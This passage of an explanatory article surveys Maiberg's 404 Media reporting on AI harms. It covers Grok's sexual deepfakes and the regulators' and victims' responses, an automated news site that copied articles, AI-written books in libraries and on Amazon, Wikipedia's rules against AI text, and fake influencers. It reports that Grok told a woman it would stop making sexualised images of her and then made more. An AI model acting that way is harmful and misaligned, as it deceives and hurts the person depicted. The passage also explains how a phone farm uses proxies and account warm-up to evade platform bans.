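The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of image-based abuse, welcomed the new criminal offense but objected to the removal rule. The Electronic Frontier Foundation also opposed the rule.

Critics worry mainly that people will use the Take It Down Act to remove lawful material. Under American copyright law, someone whose post is taken down can contest the claim, and a person who knowingly makes a false claim can be liable for damages. The Act contains neither protection. A small platform can't easily investigate a complaint in the 48 hours allowed, so it may delete whatever somebody reports, including consensual pornography, news photographs or satire. Critics also fear political enforcement by the FTC. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law for himself, saying nobody was treated worse online.

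Supporters reply that a takedown request must include a signature, contact details and a statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is nonconsensual. The definition of an intimate image is also narrow, so a politician has no right under the Act to have an insulting cartoon removed. Supporters also argue that delay harms the victim much more than removal harms the person who posted the picture, who can post it again later if it turns out to be lawful.

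The Swift case supports the argument for faster removal. X left the most popular post up for about 17 hours, so it would have met the 48-hour deadline even though tens of millions of people saw the picture. But the objection about false claims still stands. The Act protects platforms from lawsuits over images they remove in good faith, even lawful ones, and can penalise them for leaving up unlawful ones, so a cautious company will remove too much. Congress could reduce this problem without making victims wait by letting people appeal after a removal and penalising those who knowingly lie in a request.

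### Regulators and lawsuits after Grok

Governments outside the United States acted faster than American regulators. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia and the Philippines followed within a week. All three had restored access by 1 February, after X or xAI promised changes. French ministers reported Grok's images to prosecutors on 2 January, and police searched X's Paris offices a month later as part of a wider criminal investigation. Prosecutors summoned Musk to a hearing in April, but he didn't attend.

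The European Commission called Grok's output "illegal" and told X to keep relevant documents until the end of 2026. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January, and the British government said it would bring into force a law against creating nonconsensual intimate images with AI. Data protection regulators in Ireland and Britain have opened their own cases. In June 2026 Canada's privacy commissioner found that Grok's image generation had broken Canadian privacy law.

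California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation on 14 January, the same day X promised to stop Grok's account from undressing real people. By then X had faced two weeks of bad publicity and had responded mainly by charging for the feature. The threat of bans and prosecutions may have persuaded it to go further, although the company hasn't explained its decision.

Victims have also gone to court. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in January over sexualised pictures of her, some based on a childhood photograph. She says Grok agreed to stop making them and then made many more. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued in March, alleging that someone used xAI's tools to turn their photographs into fake nudes, which people then traded in chatrooms for other CSAM. They want the court to ban Grok from producing such images at all, which would go further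 than the Take It Down Act or X's own rules. The British MP Jess Asato sued in June.

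## Machine-written articles and books: an automated news site and public libraries

Maiberg also reports on machine-written text, which is less harmful than sexual deepfakes. Journalists lose readers to copies of their work, and libraries and book buyers pay for books that nobody has checked. In June 2024 he commissioned an automated news site to find out how the business works.

### Building Prototype.Press

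404 Media published *We Tried to Replace 404 Media With AI* on 25 June 2024. Maiberg had read reports by the Wall Street Journal and NewsGuard, which rates news sites, about freelancers who build fake news sites for very little money. AI executives kept predicting that their products would do his job, so he decided to test whether one could. Molloy (2024), in *Packaged and Repackaged*, credited Maiberg with the experiment and called the article "brilliant".

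He searched Fiverr, a freelance marketplace, for "automated news" and found 471 offers, priced from $10 to $300. He hired Mohamed Sawah, a freelancer in Turkey whom NewsGuard had linked to four AI-generated news sites. Maiberg picked a layout, asked for "hard news" and named 404 Media and The Verge as sites he liked. Two days later Sawah delivered Prototype.Press, with a logo and already full of articles. Maiberg had spent less than an hour on the project.

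The site ran on WordPress with an add-on called WordPress Automatic Plugin, which collected new articles from 404 Media, Wired, CNET, The Verge and the innovation section of Forbes. The plugin passed each article to ChatGPT, apparently with instructions to summarise it, and published the result. Sawah advised against AI-generated pictures because they would cost more and be less accurate, so the site copied the pictures from the original articles. It published 53 articles on Monday 17 June, whereas 404 Media's four reporters publish between two and six a day.

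Maiberg thought the articles were well written and found no factual errors in them. But one rewrite of his own work kept mentioning "the author" without naming him or linking to his article. Another described plainly how people got around the filters on a video generator, but ChatGPT added a final paragraph about the "exciting possibilities" of such tools and the need for developers and users to work together. Maiberg thought the articles were good enough for someone who reads a headline and skims the rest, as most people do.

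His colleagues found the site funny for about 30 seconds, until they noticed that it had also copied an investigation by Wired. He then hid the site from the public.

The experiment is good evidence that anyone can copy a news site's work on the day it's published, even without technical skill. It was a poor test of whether AI can replace reporters, because a program that only rewrites other people's articles can never break a story, however good the language model is.

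### An old trade with better software

Much of the technology was older than ChatGPT. The plugin's maker had sold it almost 40,000 times since March 2011. Before language models, customers could connect it to an article spinner, a program that replaces words with synonyms so that a copied text looks new. AJ Kohn, a consultant who helps companies appear in search results, told Maiberg that such sites had existed for at least 15 years. People used to call them "splogs", short for spam blogs. ChatGPT made the copies much more readable, but the sites' purpose was still to attract visitors from Google and show them advertisements.

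Muhammad Atef, who developed the plugin, told Maiberg that users were responsible for what they copied. Fiverr said it allowed automated blogs because some republish material that is free to reuse, such as government documents. Sawah said he always advised clients to credit their sources, though the site he built for Maiberg didn't do so. Google pointed to a March 2024 update meant to reduce unoriginal content in its results, and said AI-generated text doesn't in itself break its rules.

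Atef also argued that search engines had been able to identify the original copy of an article for ten years. But in January 2024, Google ranked some AI rewrites above 404 Media's original stories, which suggests otherwise. Kohn's account, that Google catches most of these sites but often only after they have made money, is more convincing.

### What a rewritten article costs and earns

Sawah charged $250 for a site that used AI. Hosting and a web address cost $59.88 for a year, and the plugin cost $42. Tax and service fees made up the remaining $13.75 of the $365.63 total. The total appears to leave out ChatGPT's usage charges, since 404 Media already had an account for its reporting.

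At 53 articles a day, the site would publish 19,345 articles in its first year, at a cost of just under two cents each. Kohn estimated that some of these sites earn $20 for every thousand views, or two cents a view. At that rate, one view would cover the cost of an article, and about 18,300 views would cover the cost of the whole site. Kohn thought a site could easily get 500,000 clicks before Google noticed, which would bring in about $10,000, or 27 times what Maiberg spent.

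Maiberg tested only the cost side of this calculation. Prototype.Press had almost no visitors, and the income figures come from Kohn, who based them on sites he runs himself. An experienced consultant probably earns more per visitor than a beginner with a $100 package from Fiverr. At $2 per thousand views, the site would need about 183,000 views to break even, and many such sites may never reach that number. The suppliers have a safer business. If every customer paid $42, the plugin alone has brought in roughly $1.7 million.

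An original article can take 404 Media from less than an hour to a few months to produce, and advertising alone can't pay for that work. Maiberg drew some comfort from the outlet's reliance on subscribers, because a site that only copies articles has nothing to offer readers who would pay for new reporting. Relying on subscribers only helps, though, if those readers can still find the original articles.

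Since then, larger operators have adopted the method. National Today, a site run by an American public relations agency, rewrote articles from hundreds of newsrooms, according to *PR-byrå driver fejknyhetssajt*, Realtid's Swedish summary of an investigation by the technology site Futurism. Futurism counted 300 articles from one day before it stopped counting. In one of them, the software replaced a NASA astronaut's name with "John Doe". Google acted against the site after Futurism asked about it.

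Another outlet, the South Florida Standard, published about three stories a day under the names of reporters who didn't exist, according to The Florida Trib's *The rise and fall of an AI-driven ‘local news outlet’* (2026). Its administrators took it offline after The Florida Trib began asking questions.

*How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) described a company that buys legitimate news sites and fills them with AI-written articles. An established site presumably comes with readers and a good Google ranking, both of which Prototype.Press lacked. The brothers claim 50 million page views a month. At Kohn's rate that would be worth $1 million, but nobody has confirmed the traffic, and their advertising may pay much less.

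### How AI-generated books reach public libraries

Machine-written text can also make money through libraries, where the public pays for the loans. *AI-Generated Slop Is Already In Your Public Library* (Maiberg, 2025), published on 4 February, explains how the two main ebook suppliers for American public libraries work. OverDrive, the company behind the Libby app, lets librarians choose which titles to offer. Hoopla makes a library accept its entire catalogue and charges the library each time somebody borrows a book. A library can set a maximum price per loan, such as $5, but can't reject a particular title.

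Once a publisher gets a book into Hoopla's catalogue, any library's customers can borrow it at public expense, even if no librarian has ever seen it. Most of the search terms Maiberg tried returned books that looked AI-generated. One was a diet cookbook for people with fatty livers. Its author, Magda Tangy, had no other presence online, and a detection company rated her portrait 85 per cent likely to be AI-generated. Another author had produced about 40 books in a year, on subjects from Taylor Swift to home security.

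Most of this evidence is circumstantial. Maiberg inferred the use of AI from the prose, the covers and the authors' output, and said such books were impossible to count exactly. He had firmer proof for one mystery novel, *The Unknown Guest*, whose US Copyright Office entry describes its text as "generated by artificial intelligence".

Michael Blackwell, who runs a county library system in Maryland, worried that a cancer patient might follow a recipe that was dangerous for them. He said readers assume they can trust whatever a library offers. Luca Bartlomiejczyk, a librarian in Connecticut, was concerned about books that summarise other books. The publisher IRB Media had hundreds of these on Hoopla. Someone looking for Kristin Hannah's novel *The Women* could easily borrow a summary by mistake, and the library would still have to pay.

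Librarians were complaining about poor-quality ebooks, which they called "vendor slurry", before ChatGPT existed. In February 2022 two library groups found a book denying the Holocaust among Hoopla's top results for "Holocaust". Hoopla removed the titles the groups had named, which it said came from a network of more than 18,000 publishers. AI has made the problem worse because one person can now write enough to fill a shelf in a week, while librarians still have to check each book by hand.

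The librarians Maiberg interviewed wanted labels and the right to choose, and none wanted to ban books simply because AI had written them. Some were afraid to complain at all because they didn't want to look like censors when conservative groups were demanding that libraries remove books about race and LGBTQ rights. The worry is understandable, but deciding not to buy a carelessly made cookbook is an ordinary part of a librarian's job.

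### What Hoopla changed

Six days after the story appeared, Hoopla emailed librarians to promise a plan. A second email, which Hoopla sent on 14 February and 404 Media obtained, gave details. Hoopla had removed nearly all summaries, except those from established publishers such as the publisher of CliffsNotes. It had also removed some authors and publishers of poor-quality AI books, revised its policy for choosing titles, and reminded libraries that they could opt out of books that publishers had labelled as AI-generated.

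When Maiberg checked, the number of IRB Media titles had fallen from hundreds to about a dozen, and the liver cookbook was gone. A book about Elon Musk was still listed, but nobody could borrow it.

Hoopla thanked librarians for their feedback and didn't attribute the changes to 404 Media. But *404 Media on Hoopla's AI Generated Content*, a post by the library group ReadersFirst, pointed out that many librarians had already complained to Hoopla's owner. The company acted within a week of the story, so the publicity probably prompted the changes.

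The opt-out is the weakest of the changes because it works only if publishers admit to using AI, and someone who invents an author and her portrait is unlikely to do that. Jennie Rose Halperin, the director of the advocacy group Library Futures, called Hoopla's statement "very light on details" and said Hoopla still avoided responsibility for what it sold. Genson (2025) reported in *Public libraries confronted with influx of AI-generated audiobooks* that in April 2025 the public library in Birmingham, Michigan, was still finding AI-generated books on Hoopla. Maiberg interviewed Halperin about censorship and AI for a 404 Media podcast in September 2026.

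Bookshops have the same weakness when they sell from a supplier's catalogue. Powell's, a large independent bookseller in Oregon, sold a customer a sewing guide by "Stem School", an author with 334 listings on the Powell's website. The book came from the distributor Ingram, according to Willamette Week's *How AI-Generated Books Ended Up on Powells.com and Other Indie Sites* (2026). Ingram bans books created solely by AI but allows AI-assisted ones, and it is hard to tell the two apart from a finished file alone.

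### Biographies on Amazon

Many of these books are also on Amazon. In early 2024, when the technology journalist Kara Swisher released her memoir, *Burn Book*, 404 Media's *AI-Generated Kara Swisher Biographies Flood Amazon* reported that a search for her name returned the memoir first and then a biography by "Jane Coelho". The biography's cover showed a woman who wasn't Swisher. Coelho had also published biographies of the actor Tom Selleck and the British politician Rory Stewart within the previous few weeks.

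Swisher told the Press Herald that there were "dozens and dozens" of these books. She complained to Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and the company took them down. Most authors can't email Jassy, according to Michigan Public's *Authors push back on the growing number of AI 'scam' books* (2024). Amazon has also removed books after other outlets asked it for comment. It removed 198 books after a reporter sent it a list of suspected AI-written biographies for children, according to Indicator's *Amazon is selling hundreds of seemingly AI-generated biographies for children*. Amazon earns money from such books and prints some of them.

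New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill investigated the trade in AI-written books in 2026 after finding a biography of herself. She met Bill Johns, a 70-year-old retiree in Maryland who had published 445 books on Amazon by mid-July, according to Znews' *Công xưởng xuất bản sách AI một người*, a Vietnamese summary of her article. He gives ChatGPT source material, generates a book one chapter at a time, edits it lightly and states openly that AI wrote it. He sells a few hundred copies a month and makes about $7 on each. At 300 copies, he would earn about $2,100 a month and sell an average of less than one copy per title.

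The calculation is the same as for Prototype.Press, and Amazon may also reward frequent releases. The romance novelist Coral Hart said Amazon's algorithm favours authors who release a book at least once a month, according to Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026).

### Google Books and scientific papers

Maiberg has also looked for AI text in academic work. In March 2024 he searched Google Scholar for "As of my last knowledge update", a phrase ChatGPT used when it explained how recent its information was, and got 115 results, as he reported in 404 Media's *Scientific Journals Are Publishing Papers With AI-Generated Text*. Boing Boing's *AI-generated research papers are being published everywhere* (2024) reported that one of the journals promised to accept papers within 48 hours and publish them within four days. Popular Science's *AI-generated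 nonsense is leaking into scientific journals* noted that most of his examples came from paper mills, which publish almost anything for a fee. But a more reputable journal, *Surfaces and Interfaces*, had printed a paper that began with ChatGPT's offer of "a possible introduction for your topic".

On 4 April 2024 he reported that the same search on Google Books turned up dozens of books, and that most of those in the first eight pages of results appeared to be AI-generated (*Google Books Is Indexing AI-Generated Garbage*). A guide to Twitter published in March 2024 described the site's verification process as of September 2021, before Elon Musk bought the company and changed the process.

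Maiberg was more concerned about Ngram Viewer, a Google tool that charts how often words appear in books from 1500 to 2019. Scholars use it to study how language and culture change. If Google adds recent books without filtering them, a rise in a word's use might only reflect text generated by ChatGPT. Google told 404 Media that none of the books he had flagged were in the tool, but wouldn't say whether it would keep such books out later. It didn't remove any of the flagged books from Google Books.

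A phrase search finds only the most careless publishers, since anyone who reads the text once will delete the phrase. It also picks up papers and books about ChatGPT, a limit that Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Have Thoroughly Infiltrated Scientific Publishing* acknowledged in its own search. The method can prove that a journal's checks failed but can't measure how common AI text is.

By 2026, researchers had found a subtler clue in the names that language models often reuse for invented experts, such as Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. Maiberg (2026) reported in *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* that a team from Samsung and the University of Warsaw had found 1,655 records with such authors on Zenodo, a free research repository. The records listed nonexistent journals and false publication dates, so the names probably don't belong to real people. Earlier that month, Maiberg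 had exposed Research Gold, a company that sold supposedly human-written medical research. Its founder was also called Elena Vasquez, and her name disappeared from the company's website after his story.

Invented references may do more damage than invented authors. A study of 2.5 million biomedical papers found that nearly 3,000 cited work that doesn't exist. Of those, 79 were systematic reviews, which doctors use to decide on treatments. Publishers had corrected or retracted only 1.6 per cent of the affected papers, according to Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors*.

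### How much new writing comes from AI

Broader measurements suggest that Maiberg's examples are part of a large change. A National Bureau of Economic Research study, cited in The Week's *When bots write books*, found AI-generated text in about half of Amazon's 2025 titles, up from 23 per cent two years earlier. Self-published releases in the United States rose by 39 per cent in 2025, to 3.5 million. A book that contains some AI text may still be mostly human work, but Rogelberg (2026), in *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’*, reported a stricter count, which found thousands of self-published books on Amazon that were at least half AI-generated.

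The marketing firm Graphite estimated in October 2025 that AI was producing about half of new English-language articles on the web. Language models had probably processed at least 13.5 per cent of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024, according to a study described in Undark's *Will AI Help or Hinder Scientific Publishing?* (2026). That study counted words that chatbots overuse, such as "delves". The scientists may only have asked for help with their English, and Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* reports that a later study of a million papers couldn't reliably separate such polishing from text written entirely by AI.

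Estimates like Graphite's depend on detectors, programs that detect text that reads like a language model's work. When Graphite tested its detector on articles from before ChatGPT's release, it wrongly flagged 4.2 per cent of them. It missed 0.6 per cent of the articles that Graphite had generated itself. Errors of that size hardly affect an estimate for the whole web. If the detector flags half of all articles, the true share is about 48 per cent.

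The same detector would be much less useful to a librarian. If AI had written 2,000 of the 100,000 books in a catalogue, a detector with those error rates would catch nearly all 2,000 but would also flag about 4,100 books by human authors, so two out of every three flagged books would be human-written.

Some detectors have done far worse. In 2023, Stanford researchers tested seven on essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam, and on average the detectors labelled 61 per cent as AI-generated. Newer detectors are better, and a 2025 University of Chicago study found that one, Pangram, could catch most AI text while keeping false alarms to one in 200. Even that rate would produce about 490 false alarms in the imaginary catalogue.

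A false accusation of using AI can do an author great harm. The publisher Hachette cancelled Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* after readers noticed what they took for signs of AI, including 159 uses of "sharp" or "sharply" in 247 pages. Ballard says that she did not use AI but that an acquaintance who edited the book did.

Suppliers could start with an author's publishing record, which is easier to check than prose. An author with 334 listings, or one who publishes 40 books a year on unrelated subjects, deserves a closer look whether or not a detector flags the text. Amazon already limits publishers to ten books a week, but that still allows 520 a year, far more than anyone could write or properly check.

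## Wikipedia's editors against AI-written text

Wikipedia's volunteer editors, like libraries and bookshops, usually discover machine-written text after it has been added, but they write their own rules and can delete what they don't want. Maiberg has followed them since October 2024, when 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes* described a new group, WikiProject AI Cleanup, which looks for badly written AI text with no sources. Ilyas Lebleu, one of its founders, told him that a few editors had noticed unnatural prose and reproduced the style with ChatGPT.

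For *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff ran two AI-text detectors on new pages, set to wrongly flag only 1 per cent of human-written articles. The detectors flagged about 5 per cent of roughly 3,000 English articles from August 2024 as AI-generated. That is about 150 articles, of which up to 30 could be false alarms. The researchers present the figure as a lower bound, since detectors also miss some AI text.

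### How Wikipedia normally deletes an article

An editor who wants to delete an article normally nominates it, and other volunteers then argue about it for a week. They try to reach a consensus, often on whether independent sources have covered the subject enough to justify an article. An administrator, a volunteer with extra powers, deletes the page if the discussion supports it. About a quarter of nominated articles survive.

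Wikipedia also has a faster process called speedy deletion. One person flags a page, and an administrator can delete it without a discussion if it meets a condition on a fixed list, such as being gibberish or pure advertising. Suspected AI text usually didn't qualify, because editors couldn't be certain that a machine had written it.

A week of discussion worked when a long article took its author hours to write. Wikipedia's page on large language models describes an informal "social contract" under which editors put effort into what they add so that others don't have to clean up after them. A chatbot can produce an article with a dozen plausible references in seconds, but an editor who doubts it has to look up every reference. If that takes half an hour, posting one such article a minute for an hour creates 30 hours of unpaid work. The articles also stay online while people discuss them.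 "Our tools were made for a completely different scale," Lebleu told Maiberg in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*.

### The speedy deletion rule of August 2025

In August 2025, the editors of the English Wikipedia extended speedy deletion to AI-written pages. The rule covers pages that could only plausibly have come from a language model and that apparently had no reasonable human review, according to WikiProject AI Cleanup's overview of AI policies. In November 2025, Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing listed three acceptable signs, one in the text and two in the citations.

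Editors look in the text for messages meant for the chatbot's user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on" or "as a large language model". Maiberg had searched scientific papers for the same kind of phrase. In the citations, editors look for works that don't exist or have nothing to do with the subject. They give the example of a paper on a beetle species cited in a computer science article.

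An administrator can check all of these quickly, and they suggest that the person who posted the page didn't review what the software wrote. Lebleu argued that somebody who leaves a chatbot's greeting in an article can't have read it, so the rest is "about as useful as white noise". Wording, em dashes and bulleted lists with bold headings are much weaker evidence, because people write that way too. They may prompt an editor to look more closely, but they don't justify speedy deletion on their own. Administrators also need to be careful with references, since a web page can disappear after an honest author has cited it. A book that no library or publisher has ever listed is much stronger evidence than a dead link.

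The narrow wording probably also helped the rule pass. Most editors opposed AI content but disagreed about what to do, and earlier attempts at a broad policy had failed.

But anyone who deletes the greeting and supplies real, relevant references escapes the rule, even if the article misrepresents those sources. Lebleu called the rule a "band-aid" for the most obvious cases. Even for those, WikiProject AI Cleanup's *Guide* recommends speedy deletion only if the page isn't worth keeping. If the subject deserves an article, the *Guide* recommends that editors rewrite the page or cut it to a short stub.

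### The dispute over machine-generated summaries

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, left this rule to the volunteers. Roth (2025) reports in *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content* that the Foundation's product director, Marshall Miller, compared their response to an "immune system" adapting to a new challenge. Two months earlier, the volunteers had opposed the Foundation.

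In early June 2025 the Foundation announced a two-week trial of "Simple Article Summaries" on Wikipedia's mobile site. Cohere's open-weight language model Aya would condense articles into simpler language. The idea came from a discussion at the 2024 Wikimania conference, where editors asked for clear labels and an easy way to report mistakes. In an earlier experiment with a browser extension, the summary appeared at the top of the article under a yellow "unverified" label, and readers had to click to expand it.

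Dozens of editors objected at once. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash* quotes one who begged the Foundation not to test the summaries anywhere and predicted "immediate and irreversible harm to our readers and to our reputation". Another compared the model to a single editor known to be unreliable and biased, whose text would appear above everybody else's work and whom nobody could correct.

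The complaint about control is the most persuasive, because it would hold even if the summaries were usually accurate. Wikipedia guards against mistakes by letting any reader fix them. The proposal would have put text that volunteers couldn't edit in the most prominent place on the page, labelled as unchecked. The fear of irreversible harm is less convincing, because the trial was limited to two weeks and readers had to opt in. The Foundation also had a real problem to solve, since some of Wikipedia's introductions are dense and full of jargon.

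The Foundation paused the trial a day after announcing it. A project manager admitted that the Foundation should have explained the idea better and given editors more room to discuss it, and promised not to introduce summaries without a way for editors to moderate them. 404 Media reported that the Foundation was still interested in the idea. The trial was paused because of the reaction, so it produced no evidence about how often the summaries would have been wrong.

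### Jimmy Wales asks ChatGPT about a draft

Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales revived the argument in July on his discussion page. 404 Media's *Jimmy Wales Says Wikipedia Could Use AI* covered his proposal and the editors' replies. Wales had found a draft article that a reviewer had rejected several years earlier. Someone had since tried to improve it and resubmitted it, but received the same standard message.

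Wales couldn't work out what the message referred to, so he gave the page to ChatGPT and thought its advice was "pretty good". In a passage of the story quoted on the forum Lemmy, he said that "lovingly crafted human responses" would obviously be better, but volunteers handling so many drafts didn't have time to write them. He suggested that reviewers' program for sending rejections might produce specific advice instead of a generic template.

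Editors found mistakes in the output. ChatGPT recommended citing press releases from Harvard Business School, though Wikipedia doesn't count press releases as independent evidence that a subject is notable. It confused three basic policies, which cover whether a subject deserves an article, whether sources support its claims, and how much space to give each point of view. It also suggested a source that wasn't in the draft. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Reject Founder's AI Review Proposal* described this as "non-existent sources", which is a more serious error than the one in the copied passage, because suggesting a new source can be good advice if the source exists.

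One editor worried that newcomers would believe the advice, even if it was wrong only 5 per cent of the time, and repeat it on other pages. A vague template is frustrating, but it doesn't teach anybody false rules. If each claim about policy had a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, about 40 per cent of messages with ten claims would contain at least one error.

Wales was right that the process failed the person who wrote the draft. His remedy would be safer if a reviewer read each message before sending it, although it would then save less time than he hoped. In June 2026, in AFP's *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*, he called the problem of fabricated output "very, very bad" despite improvements in newer models. He thought AI could alert editors to obscure news they might miss, but he wouldn't let it edit articles directly.

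### Fewer readers, and the Foundation's worry

In October 2025 Maiberg reported that people were viewing fewer Wikipedia pages. The Foundation had noticed an unusual amount of apparently human traffic in May, most of it from Brazil, and updated its system for detecting bots. With the new system, it found that human page views over the following months were about 8 per cent lower than in the same months of 2024, Miller said in a statement that FlowingData (2025) reproduced from Maiberg's story. Miller blamed social media and generative AI, especially search engines that answer questions directly, often with information from Wikipedia.

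The comparison is only fair if the Foundation applied the new detection rules to both years. If 3 of every 100 views it had counted as human in 2024 really came from bots, the true fall would be from 97 to 92, or about 5 per cent. The figure also counts page views rather than people, so it can't show whether readers left or opened fewer articles. Miller's explanation is plausible, since a person who gets the answer from Google has less reason to click, but page counts don't separate the effect of AI from that of social media.

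Maiberg returned to the subject in January 2026, the month of Wikipedia's 25th birthday, when he interviewed Selena Deckelmann for 404 Media's *How Wikipedia Will Survive in the Age of AI*. Deckelmann is the Wikimedia Foundation's chief product and technology officer, in charge of its infrastructure and its plans for the site. Maiberg later wrote in *Behind the Blog* that her position was unique because Wikipedia supplies some of the most valuable AI training data and is also among the sites that AI output threatens most.

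The Foundation fears that fewer visits will mean fewer new editors and donors, according to the 404 Media notes for the episode, which also list Maiberg's stories on the summaries and on Wales. Scraping bots also add to its costs. Losing editors would hurt the cleanup most, because every rule against AI text depends on volunteers to check sources. The Foundation also wants to make Wikipedia easier to use for people used to quick answers, but the obvious way to do that antagonises the volunteers it needs.

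### From a narrow rule to a ban

The editors kept extending their rules. On 24 November 2025 they adopted a guideline against using language models to write new articles "from scratch", which Willison (2025) quoted in full. It still let people use a chatbot to expand or rewrite existing articles. In February 2026 the German Wikipedia adopted a much wider ban, with almost two-thirds of voters in favour, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

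The English Wikipedia followed on 20 March 2026. Its editors voted 40 to 2 to ban the use of language models to generate or rewrite article content, Maiberg reported in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Lebleu, who proposed the new text, had expected difficulty getting it passed because a similar proposal had recently failed. But administrators were receiving more and more reports about AI text, and "cautious optimism" had turned to "genuine worry". Forty-two people are a tiny fraction of Wikipedia's editors, so the vote reflects the views of those who deal with the problem more than those of the whole community.

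The ban has two exceptions. Editors may ask a language model to suggest improvements to their own writing, if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use one to translate articles from another language's Wikipedia, subject to separate guidance. Maiberg's earlier article, *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles*, had already shown that translation was risky. A representative of OKA, a group that produces such translations, told him that "errors absolutely do occur" despite human review. OKA responded by having a second language model compare each translation with the original. This may catch omissions, but people must still check whether the cited sources support the text.

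A later Wikipedia guideline, *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content*, was in force by June 2026. It lets editors undo a whole series of edits by someone who has added AI text to many articles, without reviewing each edit. They can do this if the person has been blocked for using AI, has stopped editing, or has admitted using AI and agreed to a cleanup. Otherwise, editors must first agree on a public noticeboard that mass removal is appropriate. In every case, the edits must match the timing and pattern of other edits that were very likely AI-generated.

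If that person is the only significant author of an article, an editor can propose it for deletion. Anyone can remove the notice within five days. If nobody does, an administrator who wasn't involved checks the case and deletes the page. An editor who wants to restore text that others have removed must first review all of it and its sources, and then takes responsibility for it. Any editor can ask for a deleted article to be restored, provided they carry out the same review shortly afterwards. These rules put the work on whoever wants to keep the text, whereas in an ordinary deletion debate those who want an article gone have to make the case. That makes sense when text takes almost no effort to produce but a lot of work to check.

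Editors also got more help from software in September 2026. A filter introduced on 16 September flags citations that may come from a chatbot. Eight days later, the English Wikipedia switched on a tool that warns people when they paste text containing hidden data from one of the main chatbots. The warning requires no work from volunteers and may stop people who don't know the rules, though it won't stop those who retype the text or remove the hidden data.

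### Honest work and invented sources

Editors applying these rules will sometimes remove text that a person wrote. Wikipedia's March guideline on writing articles with large language models requires more than stylistic evidence before anybody is punished, on the grounds that some editors naturally write like a chatbot. But the guideline also creates a problem for non-native speakers, who can follow the rules by using a chatbot only to polish an honest article and still end up with the style that editors have learned to suspect.

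Experience makes editors better at recognising AI text, but perhaps less than they think. Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing cites research that found heavy users of language models judged articles correctly about 90 per cent of the time. The page concludes that an expert who tags ten pages has probably made one mistake. That would be true if half of all pages were AI-generated. If only one in 20 is, about two-thirds of the pages the expert tags will be human-written. A detector has the same problem with a library catalogue. Editors should do better because they can check the sources as well as the style, which is a good reason to keep speedy deletion tied to references.

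An invented reference looks as solid as a real one, and nobody has a personal reason to complain about a book that doesn't exist, so the reference can mislead readers for years until somebody tries to find the book. A mistaken deletion is easier to reverse because administrators can still see the deleted page and its author has a reason to complain. Quick deletion is therefore clearly the better risk for a page full of false references.

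The argument is weaker when the references are real and only the style looks suspicious. A newcomer whose first article is deleted may not know how to ask for it back and may leave, and Wikipedia needs more volunteers. The mass-removal guideline is most open to error with inactive editors, a group that includes anyone with no more than five edits to articles in the past 30 days. Somebody could therefore lose a body of work while on holiday, without a block or a noticeboard vote. Editors could find out how often well-sourced text is removed by checking the sources in a random sample of removals.

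## AI videos and fake influencers on TikTok and Instagram

Unlike Wikipedia's volunteers, people who use TikTok or Instagram can't vote for a rule against AI content or delete whatever breaks it. Only the company can change its recommendation system, the software that picks most of the videos people see by predicting what will hold each person's attention. Maiberg has reported on people who use AI to mass-produce content for these systems, often through AI influencers, which are social media personas with AI-generated faces, voices or videos. Their operators usually want to sell something.

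### Trump and Musk as motivational speakers

In February 2025 Maiberg reported on popular TikTok videos in which AI-generated voices of Donald Trump, Elon Musk and other celebrities made "quasi-motivational statements". 404 Media's *AI Slop of Musk and Trump on TikTok* took its main figure from Mantzarlis, the researcher who had traced Crushmate's traffic to Meta. Mantzarlis's *Musk & Trump AI motivational slopaganda got 700 million TikTok views* (2025) had counted 400 videos from about two dozen accounts, with more than 700 million views in total.

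That averages 1.75 million views per video. The total is the number of views, not viewers, and it doesn't indicate how many other accounts posted similar videos that hardly anyone watched.

The most popular account, Zack D Film, had 838,800 followers, but its name doesn't identify the person behind it. The motive was probably money, since TikTok's Creativity Program paid creators for popular videos longer than a minute. Media Matters' *TikTok has AI conspiracy theory problem* found in 2024 that a group of conspiracy videos with apparently AI-generated voices were all longer than that. One English-language account had 342 million views after about a year, and a Spanish-language account with the same profile picture reached 329 million in about five months. The Trump and Musk accounts could have earned money the same way, but their view counts don't prove that they did.

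A fake that people take for news is more harmful than a fake Trump offering life advice. 404 Media's *Viral Audio of JD Vance Badmouthing Elon Musk Is Fake* described AI-generated audio in which the vice president seemed to mock Musk. The audio had more than 2 million plays on TikTok alone.

### Doublespeed's phone farm

Doublespeed, a start-up that Maiberg first covered in October 2025, sold publicity from fake influencers. Its website offered to "orchestrate actions on thousands of social accounts", according to 404 Media's *a16z-Backed Startup Sells Thousands of ‘Synthetic Influencers’ to Manipulate Social Media*. Clients paid between $1,500 and $7,500 a month, according to *AI "Phone Farm" Startup Gets Funding from Marc Andreessen*. A16z, a venture capital firm that had also backed Civitai, invested $1 million in Doublespeed through its 12-week program for new companies.

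Doublespeed used AI to create the accounts and their posts, and a person did the last 5 per cent of the work. It ran the accounts from a phone farm, a bank of real smartphones. Computers called managers gave the phones tasks, and the phones went online through proxies, relays that hide where a connection comes from. A social network can easily spot hundreds of accounts that share one computer, but hundreds of phones look more like ordinary users. Before an account advertised anything, the company "warmed up" the account by making it behave like a real person's, to avoid a ban.

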